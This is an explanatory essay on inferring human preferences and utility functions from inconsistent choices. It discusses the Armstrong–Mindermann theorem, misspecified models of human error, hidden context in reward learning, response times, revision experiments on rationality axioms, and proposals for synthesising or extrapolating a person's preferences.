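Suppose the assistant asks the woman every Monday for ten weeks whether £50 should go to flood relief or to malaria nets, and she says flood relief seven times. Her response instability is 30%, whatever order the answers came in. But if she said flood relief for the first seven weeks and malaria nets for the last three, she has probably changed her mind, because three malaria-net answers in random weeks would all come last only once in 120 times. An assistant that recorded only the totals would still send most of the money to flood relief.

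The order of the answers is one of several clues, and each explanation of her inconsistency predicts a different pattern.

| What the assistant checks | Error | No opinion | Considered change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question twice in one sitting | Occasional conflicts | Conflicts about half the time | Agreement |
| The order of her answers over the weeks | Exceptions are scattered | No clear usual answer | One answer at first, then the other |
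| The same question in different words | Little difference | Her answer may follow the wording | Her new answer stays the same |
| Related questions | No change | Answers don't fit together | Answers move in the same direction |
| Her explanation when she sees both answers | She misread one | She has none, or a new one each time | She learned or reconsidered something |

None of these clues is conclusive. People can invent a reason for a change they never thought about, and someone with no opinion can seem consistent if she always picks the top option. Finding a decision close can also look like having no opinion, because in both cases she may contradict herself half the time. To tell the two apart, the assistant could make one option clearly better, for example by telling her that a donor will triple any gift to malaria nets. This should usually settle her answer if she had a view but found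 the decision close, whereas her answers may stay as erratic as before if she had no view.

Active learning, a method many researchers use to choose questions, can make this harder. A program picks each question by how much new information the answer is likely to add. It tends to pick cases where the person's preference seems most evenly balanced, which are also the cases where people change their answers most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated several kinds of instability. When the simulated people had fixed values and wavered only on close decisions, one common form of active learning still needed fewer questions than asking at random. When the values themselves varied from one answer to the next, it helped only if the variation was small. When people changed their values completely partway through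 and the cases had many characteristics, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its earlier questions to suit values they no longer held.

A person may not stand by even a real and lasting change in how she decides. In the larger kidney study, the participants with the steadiest answers relied increasingly on the characteristic they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or may have tired of comparing eight characteristics and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. The choices fit both explanations equally well, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will also have to ask people for their reasons. Asking the same questions again after a long break might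 help, because participants who had only been tired should start to care again about the characteristics they had stopped considering.

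## Why inconsistent answers fit many utility functions

Even perfectly predictable choices can fit several explanations. A choice depends on both what a person wants and how she decides, and an observer sees only the choice.

### Three accounts of one pattern

Suppose the woman plays the game in which she can avoid learning the other player's payoffs. When she sees that their interests conflict, she always chooses B ($5 each) over A ($6 for her and $1 for him). When his payoffs are hidden, she never clicks to reveal them, and she chooses the option that gives her $6. At least three descriptions of her fit this behaviour.

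She may care about the other player as much as about herself, so that λ, the weight on his welfare, is 1, but have lapses. When she can see the payoffs, B is worth 5 + 5 = 10 to her and A is worth 6 + 1 = 7. When they are hidden, it doesn't occur to her that her choice could reduce the other player's payoff, so she doesn't click, although she would gain from clicking by her own standard.

Or she may care little, with a λ of 0.1, but feel $1.50 worse whenever she knowingly takes money at someone else's expense. When she can see the payoffs, A is worth 6 + 0.1 − 1.5 = 4.6 to her and B is worth 5.5, so she shares. On this account she is right not to click when the payoffs are hidden, because A is worth 6.3 to her if she doesn't look and she can expect only 6.0 if she does. Looking is worth less because half the time she will have to share to avoid feeling bad.

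Her λ may instead depend on the situation, with a value of 1 when she can see what happens to the other player and 0 when she can't. Before she clicks, the other player doesn't matter to her, and clicking could only lead her to give up a dollar for that player's sake.

| Account | λ | What an assistant acting unseen would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| She cares but has lapses | 1 | Look up the payoffs and share |
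| She dislikes looking selfish | 0.1 | Keep the $6 |
| Her concern depends on what she sees | 1 or 0 | Unclear, because the assistant sees the payoffs and she doesn't |

Across a hundred decisions in which her interests conflict with other people's, the first assistant would give up $100 of her money so that others got $400 more. The second would give up nothing, because she feels no guilt about choices she doesn't make herself. In the third case, the designers would have to decide whether the assistant's knowledge counts as hers. More rounds of the same game would not help them tell which account is right, because all three predict the same choices in every round.

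### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation and plays the part of a utility function. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, meaning what she does in every possible situation:

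p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They prove that for every reward function there is a planner that turns it into her policy. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. If the observer assumes nothing about her planner, her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

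Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The table applies three of them to the woman who puts on a film on Tuesday.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behaviour for any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and films are simply what she does |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and never makes a mistake |
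| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

The last two pairs are mirror images of each other, and every pair has one. If an observer reverses all the rewards and also assumes that the woman pursues the opposite of what she wants, the predicted behaviour stays the same. For example, a woman who wants to help strangers and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to harm them but acts against that aim just as reliably.

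Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as the arbitrary unit of the rewards, and others disappear once the observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments, but this ambiguity remains even then.

This ambiguity also leaves an AI system with no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Suppose the best and worst courses are as far apart as possible under one reward function. That function and its reverse both fit the person's behaviour, and the system's regrets under the two add up to the whole distance, so at least one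 of them must be half or more.

### Why the simplest pair does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But the absurd pairs are only slightly longer than the policy. The second, for example, just adds an instruction to give one point to whatever the policy does.

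A pair that people would find reasonable needs more information, because it has to include how strong each bias is and where it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Judgements about how much is bias differ between cultures and people, and even one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

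Armstrong and Mindermann offer qualitative arguments that reasonable pairs are longer, but this is still a conjecture. Length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair had the shortest description, but they would need to know the right pair first. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only two minus signs.

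Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but mixtures of them would remain. For example, the woman could be perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent to everything at weekends.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives.

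The theorem still matters after common sense has ruled out the absurd pairs, such as the one in which the woman hates everything she does. All three accounts of her behaviour in the sharing game remain plausible, because generous people have lapses, some people share out of shame, and others are moved by what is in front of them.

The assumptions also affect how an AI system treats the person it is learning from. If it assumes she is always rational, it can show her a manipulative advertisement, watch her buy the product and conclude that she wanted it. If it assumes that she pursues her aims badly, it can serve those aims better by taking decisions away from her.

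### Modelling the bias

One practical approach is to list the mistakes people are likely to make, then infer their preferences and mistakes together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for imaginary people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way.

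Their algorithm considers many possible Alices. They differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about it, how strongly they favour immediate pleasures, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act. The algorithm then applies Bayes' rule:

P(kind of person | route) ∝ P(route | kind of person) × P(kind of person).

If Alice had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. So either she walks very randomly or she prefers the café, though not by enough to resist doughnuts once they are close. Another walker, Beth, goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests she knows she would give in.

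In one example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. When the algorithm allows for present bias, it gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. Without that possible explanation, it infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgements of 50 people who saw the same three walks. Of these, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to an even split. People's judgements are also an odd standard here, as Evans and colleagues partly recognise when they call for alternatives, and an imaginary walker has no true preference to check against. In another of their experiments, people who did not know what Alice knew often suggested that she was unaware of the nearer branch or liked the second branch better. The algorithm also includes such explanations, and gives a probability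 for each instead of choosing one.

The theorem still applies to this method, which works because Evans and colleagues supply a short list of planners, none of which minimizes its own utility, and treat the pull of nearby pleasures as a bias. Someone who thought Alice's real preference was the one she had at the door of the doughnut shop could accept every number the algorithm produced and still decide to buy her doughnuts.

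*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to language models that choose how much to contribute in a multi-round game, so that uncertainty about how they decide carries over into the estimates of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume a fixed way of behaving, although people learn as they go.

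### When the model of the bias is wrong

If the walker likes doughnuts more and wanted a salad once, an assistant using the algorithm of Evans and colleagues would probably send him to the café. Leaving out a real bias can do as much damage. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared algorithms that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed noisy rationality, meaning that the person is more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the person's preferences easier to infer.

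One example is a person who looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because she never notices a much larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes she considered both infers that she can't value the nearby reward much less.

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred rewards. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small bias designed to mislead can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), however, shows that for a very wide class of models, even a tiny mistake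 about the person's discount rate, or about how the world responds to her actions, can remove any guarantee of an accurate inference. The results are compatible because Hong and Bhatia's guarantee depends on their additional assumptions. Better models of human behaviour should help if real people meet those assumptions.

Designers can't rely on a poor fit to warn them. Steinhardt and Evans argue on the AI Alignment Forum that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, which is no assurance that it has correctly inferred what it can't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a case in which the inferred rewards reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly and are still wrong:

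inferred reward = true reward + discounted value of where the action leads − value of where she is now.

Suppose the woman goes to Portuguese lessons only because they will make her fluent. The inferred rewards could assign the value of that fluency to the evening itself and still predict her attendance exactly. If the school then stopped teaching and only held parties, an assistant relying on those rewards would keep sending her there. Some predictions would still be correct. For example, if someone offered her a bonus of known value for each lesson, the inferred rewards and her true ones would imply the same change in her attendance.

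### One person in two moods

The woman may also want different things at different times. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the data a reward model receives. It could be the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, a passing error or the day of the week. Suppose the hidden context in the woman's answers is her mood.

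| Mood | Share of evenings | Value of the film | Value of the lesson | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 5 | 4 | Film |
| Second | 40% | 1 | 9 | Lesson |
| Average | | 3.4 | 6.0 | Film, 60 to 40 |

She picks the film six times out of ten, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it the higher score, by log(60/40), or about 0.4. An assistant that followed the scores would book a film every evening, which would give her an average of 3.4, while a lesson every evening would give her 6.0. Another thousand choices would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

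A comparison records which option she prefers but not by how much. If the lesson were worth 2 instead of 9 in the second mood, she would make the same choices, but the film would have the higher average, 3.4 to 3.2. No method that uses only her choices can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average utility.

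They also show that if every pair of options comes up equally often, the model ranks them by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. The ranking therefore depends on what else is on the list. If we add a walk that is worth 3 in the first mood and 5 in the second, the film beats both the lesson and the walk 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The lesson beats the film 40% of the time but always beats the walk, so it averages 70% and now comes first, even though nothing about the woman has changed.

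Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds a random amount to each option's value, drawn independently from the same, reasonably ordinary distribution. Small slips of attention might work this way, but her moods don't, because the mood that makes the lesson more valuable also makes the film less valuable.

The same calculation applies to a group of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on university admissions. Most users would rather not read about a grant for poor families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time, but a poorer student may lose her place.

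The example of the two moods assumes that a point of value means the same in both. Her choices don't establish this, because a separate utility function for each mood would have its own arbitrary zero and unit. An assistant needs a further assumption to say that the lesson matters more to her in the second mood than the film does in the first, for example that her ratings of past evenings all use the same scale.

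If the assistant could detect her mood, it wouldn't need to average across moods. It could offer the film in the first mood and the lesson in the second, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. When nobody has recorded the context, designers can still look for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, and measures how much of the variation the options explain. In one version, this share was 0.89 for chatbot replies judged by helpfulness and 0.77 for replies judged by harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets. So the method can show that something is missing but can't identify it, and the proof about averages still applies to the method.

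### What response times add

How long someone takes to choose can indicate how strong her preference is. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to recover the average preference, which can't be recovered from choices alone. They assume the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. In this model, a person's evidence wanders randomly, but with a steady drift towards the option she prefers, and she chooses when it reaches a threshold b on either side. The drift v is the difference in utility between the options, so strong preferences usually lead to quick decisions. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

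In the first mood, the film leads by 1, so v is 1. In the second, the lesson leads by 8. With a threshold of 1, the woman would take about six times as long to decide in the first mood as in the second. She would therefore choose the film more often than the lesson, but more slowly. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from the time it took, so that the weighted choices average out to the true mean difference in utility, which here is a lead of 2.6 for the lesson. They also show how to estimate the threshold from the decision times, and their method works even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

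They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. On a measure where 1 means that the estimated weights on money and delay have the right proportions, their method reached about 0.998, and a method based on choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 or 0.994. Both are very good, so the gain here was small. The "right" proportions came from models of each participant's choices, because nobody could observe their utilities directly.

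The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. If the woman is in a hurry in her second mood, her quick choices will look like strong preferences. In the experiments with electric shocks, the people who gave up the most money to spare a stranger tended to take longer over those choices, so someone using a drift-diffusion model could mistake their care for indifference.

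*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that response times help most when preferences are strong, which seems to be when choices are least informative. Someone who always picks the lesson could prefer it by 5 points or by 50, and only the speed of her answers would differ.

### Tests, explanations and shared assumptions

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses among options that either go well or don't, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose her evening classes go well half the time, but she remembers 40% of the bad ones as good, so she remembers 70% of all her classes as good. If she misremembers her other options at the same rate, her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose classes do go well 70% of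 the time and whose other options also go well more often than hers. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't intervene can do no better than guess which of the two she is, however long he watches.

Biechy and colleagues find a way to detect confirmation bias, in which a person overlooks more failures the more confident she already is. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one carries on. In simulations, 16 failures were enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. They add that so many failures would drive real users away, and that nobody should be allowed to fabricate outcomes. The test can also be useless when the bias doesn't depend on what the person believes.

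Observing the actual outcomes is a less disruptive solution. In the same simulations, an observer who could see them learned whether the person was biased. An assistant could get this information about the woman's classes by testing her Portuguese, without sabotaging any classes.

Another proposal is to learn how people err on tasks where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests training a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it can infer rewards from new behaviour. If the woman played a game for a fixed prize, the assistant could see how she lapses. It would still have to assume that she lapses in the same way when the money could go to somebody else.

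*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives conditions under which an observer can recover exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if her decisions aren't optimal. Surprisingly, this is easier when the decisions involve more uncertainty.

Examining how someone reached a decision can distinguish between motives that would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls after her opponent Bob bets with great confidence. She might want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner,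 and whether it called when that chance was high or low. They would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance, and human brains have no labelled variables.

With people, the nearest substitute is to ask them. An explanation is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it, but it becomes informative if the listener assumes that people are mostly sincere and know something about their own motives. That assumption is weakest for the sharing game. Suppose the assistant asks the woman why she didn't click. If she had a lapse, she will say that it hadn't occurred to her, but she may well say the same if she didn't want to look selfish.

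The assistant could learn more by changing the game so that the other player's payoffs appear automatically unless she clicks to hide them. If she had only been having lapses, she would leave them visible and share. She would hide them if she wanted to avoid feeling guilty, but she might also hide them if her concern depends on what she sees and she knows this about herself. To separate those last two explanations, the assistant would have to show her the payoffs, ask whether she wants the other player to have the $5 or only wants not to be the person who refused it, and decide how far to believe her.

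## Whether reflection brings the answers into agreement

Instead of asking the woman to explain one choice at a time, the assistant could put two conflicting answers side by side. It could show her that she wanted a tenth of her money to go to strangers and then refused to send £250 of her £2,500 pay, and ask her to sort it out. If she could do this for every conflict, the assistant might not need a theory of how she errs, because she would have found the mistakes herself. This hope rests on four premises:

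1. When someone's answers conflict, at least one of them is a mistake.
2. If she sees the conflict, she will correct the mistake.
3. Her corrections will lead to the same final answers, whatever order she makes them in.
4. Her final answers should count for more than her first ones.

If all four premises are true, the assistant can fit a utility function to the corrected answers and pursue whatever scores highest. The first premise is too strong as a general claim, since someone who answers differently as a taxpayer and as an official may have understood both questions. But many conflicts look like mistakes, and experimenters can check whether people regard them as mistakes.

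### Letting people revise their gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then gave them choices in which people often break those rules.

Six of the rules were axioms of rational choice, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from just A and B. For each rule, a student decided whether to have her choices between gambles made by that rule or to choose for herself, without knowing which gambles would come up. The prizes were real and went up to $30, so she had a reason to adopt only rules she trusted. Some students might have adopted any rule an experimenter showed them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity,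 for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers C to A.

Students adopted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between gambles. Adopting an axiom evidently didn't help them follow it. They broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

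Finally, each student saw every conflict between a rule she had adopted and the gambles she had chosen. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

| Rule | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer to the same question | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
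| Ignore a part that both gambles share, whatever it is | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a gamble with plainly worse chances | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, students changed both the rule and the gambles, or changed the gambles in a way that still broke the rule.)

When students resolved a conflict with an axiom, they usually kept the axiom and changed their choices between gambles, which supports the second premise. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. The overall figure of 47% also depends on the mix of gambles, because 194 of the 468 conflicts involved the rule in the sixth row. If the six axioms were weighted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

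Some students may have got tired. Students left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, in which students had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share of conflicts left in place rose from 33% to 65%.

However, students also changed their gambles in a fifth of the conflicts with the opposite rules, which make little sense. Some apparent corrections must therefore come from deference to whatever rule is on the screen. In an online follow-up with 500 people that tested only independence, participants changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with the rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers online.

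The follow-up also included problems that measure whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Participants with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores changed their gambles about as often as they dropped independence (27% against 30%). So the people who seem best at reflecting were divided about whether their gambles or their acceptance of independence was the mistake, which is a problem for the third premise.

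### Which corrections hold up

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found less encouraging results. They gave each person's record on an axiom equal weight, however many times she broke it, and compared corrections towards each axiom with corrections towards its opposite. They found a clear difference for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not for the other four axioms. The comparison is weak evidence about the rule of giving the same answer to the same question, because students had only seven conflicts with its opposite.

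They then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Among people who had adopted the axiom and broken it, the average person changed her gambles to fit the axiom in 21% of her conflicts. For the opposite rule, the figure was 7%. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the new participants had also adopted the opposite rule, so many probably weren't reading closely. Someone who answers an assistant's questions on her phone may be more like these participants than like a student in a laboratory.

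People might fail to correct a choice because they reject the axiom or because they can't see how it applies. Bayle and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the axioms that involve mixtures of gambles. That is plausible for the rule against choosing plainly worse chances, since hardly anyone wants a smaller chance of winning money. It is less convincing for independence, because Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, and two recent studies by Steven Humphrey and Nadja-Yasmin Kruse found the same. Bayle and colleagues also conclude that people who violate independence may be rejecting it.

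### From gambles to gifts and evenings

Evidence for the second premise also comes from choices about money and risk. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments, saw where these conflicted and reconsidered them. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. Most of the gamblers whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their preference reversals also changed an answer. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard violations of axioms as mistakes, and their methods all involve some education or "preaching".

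We can't assume that people would treat their gifts in the same way. List's dictators appear to break the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom with the best support in the revision experiments. Some of them would leave the other student's money alone when they could take it, but give some of their own when they could only give. If the woman did both and the experimenter showed her the conflict, she could correct it by giving in both games or by keeping her money in both, and either would satisfy the axiom. She could also reply that there is no conflict, because leaving the money alone is kind when she could have taken it, but amounts to refusing to give when she couldn't. A gambler couldn't say this, because a 20% chance of $10 is worth the same to her whatever her other options are.

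A test for enjoyment and aims would be easier to design. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that their method could apply to dynamic consistency, the rule that people should carry out their plans unless they learn something new. If the woman adopted this rule and then put on a film despite her plan, the experimenter could see whether she gave up the rule, the plan or the film. Plans aren't automatically the better guide, since people make them before they feel Tuesday's tiredness. But she might see nothing to correct. In the happiness surveys, few of the students who chose against their expected happiness called their choice a mistake.

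### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a method that doesn't require people to resolve their conflicting preferences first. An AI system would collect a person's many small preferences, including contradictory ones, and combine them into one utility function. He explains the method in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

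The process starts with partial preferences, which compare situations within the small model of the world that someone has in mind at the time. For example, a man planning to see a film would rather take a friend than go alone, and his model contains only the film, himself and the friend. Armstrong looks for preferences in these models because people can lie about what they want and can fail to choose it. The proof doesn't apply to the models, because they are part of how someone thinks, not part of her behaviour. But treating what ranks higher in the model as what she prefers is still a normative assumption.

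The AI system would find many of these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because long ones could lead her into an unusual state of mind and create new preferences. The system would also estimate a weight for each preference, based on how strongly she holds it.

Next, it would extend each preference to cases she hasn't considered, so a wish to avoid a dark alley might become a general dislike of violence. It would then put the preferences on a common scale and add them up. If the woman's wish to rest favours the film by 3 points and her wish to talk to people in Lisbon favours the Portuguese lesson by 2, the total favours the film by 1.

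The third step brings in meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of one's preferences should prevail. Suppose she wishes tiredness had less influence on how she spends her evenings. If this meta-preference halves the weight of her wish to rest, the lesson outweighs the film by 2 to 1.5. If it reduces the weight by only a fifth, the film still outweighs the lesson, by 2.4 to 2. A meta-preference doesn't automatically overrule the preferences it is about, so a vague wish to be more disciplined might change nothing.

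Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently, because he considers them more fragile. Suppose the woman wants to be a generous person and a good sister. One way of spending the year scores 9 for generosity and 1 for sisterhood, and another scores 4 for both. Adding the scores favours the first, by 10 to 8. Armstrong's default is closer to comparing the lowest scores. That favours the second, by 4 to 1, and stops her from losing one part of her identity for the sake of another. Her meta-preferences, including her views on how the AI system should combine her preferences, could change these defaults.

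Armstrong wants the process to end in a utility function because a utility function is stable. People with inconsistent preferences can lose things they value for nothing, as the gambler in the money pump did, and he expects such losses to push their preferences towards a utility function anyway. He would rather choose the function deliberately than let preferences drift into one.

Armstrong accepts that other reasonable defaults would produce a different function. He says the process constructs the function rather than discovering it, and he hopes that any sensible version will at least avoid disasters, since a person's strong preferences against disasters are among the inputs. That hope is reasonable for outcomes nearly everyone would hate, but it helps less with λ, the weight she puts on strangers' welfare. The assistant would avoid disaster with a λ of either 0.1 or 0.5, but it would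 give away very different amounts of her money.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that contradictions are relatively easy to handle, and that cases people have never considered are harder. If a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like an autocrat, people can classify this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as democracy, which they should put up with until the next vote. They have preferences about these categories but not about the case itself. Armstrong therefore advises against going so far from ordinary human life that familiar moral categories break down.

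### What wiser people would want

Armstrong's method leaves most of a person's character as it is. It would remove preferences that depend on factual errors, but a selfish person would still get a selfish utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is more ambitious. An AI system would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would take into account how people might develop together, and act where their wishes agree.

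In the woman's case, such a system would predict what share of her income she would say she should give away if she had learned what the money could do, thought about it for as long as she needed and overcome the habits she dislikes in herself. The proposal could therefore correct a moral outlook that she would outgrow, whereas Armstrong's method would keep it. But nobody can check the prediction by asking her, because she hasn't gone through those changes.

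Armstrong distrusts this kind of idealisation. Philosophers say a person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her judgements and principles until they fit together. Armstrong points out that people with very simple preferences reach this state easily, and that someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts to resolve. He argues that if people with very different starting points all end up with similar preferences, they have lost much of what they cared about in the process.

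That last argument is not decisive. Schoolchildren with different wrong answers to a sum also converge when they check their working, and nobody regrets the lost variety. Whether convergence is good depends on whether the question has a right answer. A question about what malaria nets achieve has one, but it is much less obvious that a choice between films and Portuguese does.

### When the order decides the result

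The third premise is that the order of reflection makes no difference. Suppose the woman prefers films to Portuguese, Portuguese to overtime, and overtime to films. She sees that her preferences are circular and wants to fix them. Reversing any one of the three answers would make them consistent.

| Answer she reverses | Ranking she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Films over Portuguese | Portuguese, overtime, films |
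| Portuguese over overtime | Overtime, films, Portuguese |
| Overtime over films | Films, Portuguese, overtime |

Each of the three options comes first in one of the rankings. If she tends to keep the answers she has already confirmed and change the one she reviews last, the assistant will determine her ranking by choosing the order in which she reviews them. Bayle and colleagues noticed a similar ambiguity in the original gambles, where one choice could conflict with several others and a student could restore consistency in more than one way. For their own experiment, they changed the gambles so that each conflict was separate from the others.

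The best reply is that people don't correct their answers arbitrarily. They may change whichever answer they were least sure of, and then the order would matter less. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest, and switched them all to what the rule recommended. The assistant could also take the woman through the same conflicts in several orders, on different days, and rely only on the conclusions that stay the same. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the system similarly acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But some comparisons stay unsettled, so the result may be an incomplete ranking that no utility function can represent.

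### Small steps to a distant place

The woman might also approve of every step in her reflection and still be appalled by where it leads. Suppose she wishes she were slightly more generous. The slightly more generous woman wishes the same, and so does each of her successors. After fifty steps, she gives away everything except what she needs to keep earning, has dropped Portuguese, and no longer visits her sister because the train fare could buy malaria nets. The woman who started might well reject this life, even though each change along the way was small and she wanted it at the time.

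In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) raised this worry about coherent extrapolated volition, using successive versions of himself as the example. One reply in the readers' comments is that he had described a different process, closer to carrying out what people now think they want, whereas the proposal concerns what they would want if they were much smarter. Greater intelligence would rule out some bad paths, such as those that depend on an error a smarter person would notice. But the woman's fifty steps needn't contain an error, and being smarter doesn't by itself determine how generous she should be.

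The other reply is to let the first and last versions of a person confer, each with whatever facts she considers relevant. If the first version rejects the last one's values even after hearing her reasons, the process has gone too far. The reader who discussed this saw two problems. A very intelligent final version might brainwash the first, even if the two could exchange only short written statements. A racist might also reject a later self who was no longer racist.

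Giving the starting self a veto is hard to defend in the racist's case. People who have changed their minds about race don't usually think their earlier selves should have been able to prevent it. A veto would protect both the woman's visits to her sister and the racist's prejudice. To treat the two differently, the designers would have to rely on their own view of which changes are improvements, which using her reflection was meant to avoid.

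### Whether there is an inner self to recover

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much work on correcting people's choices assumes an "inner rational agent", a self with consistent preferences inside a psychology that distorts them. If such a self exists, removing the distortions will reveal what the person wanted all along. Infante and his colleagues see no psychological evidence for it.

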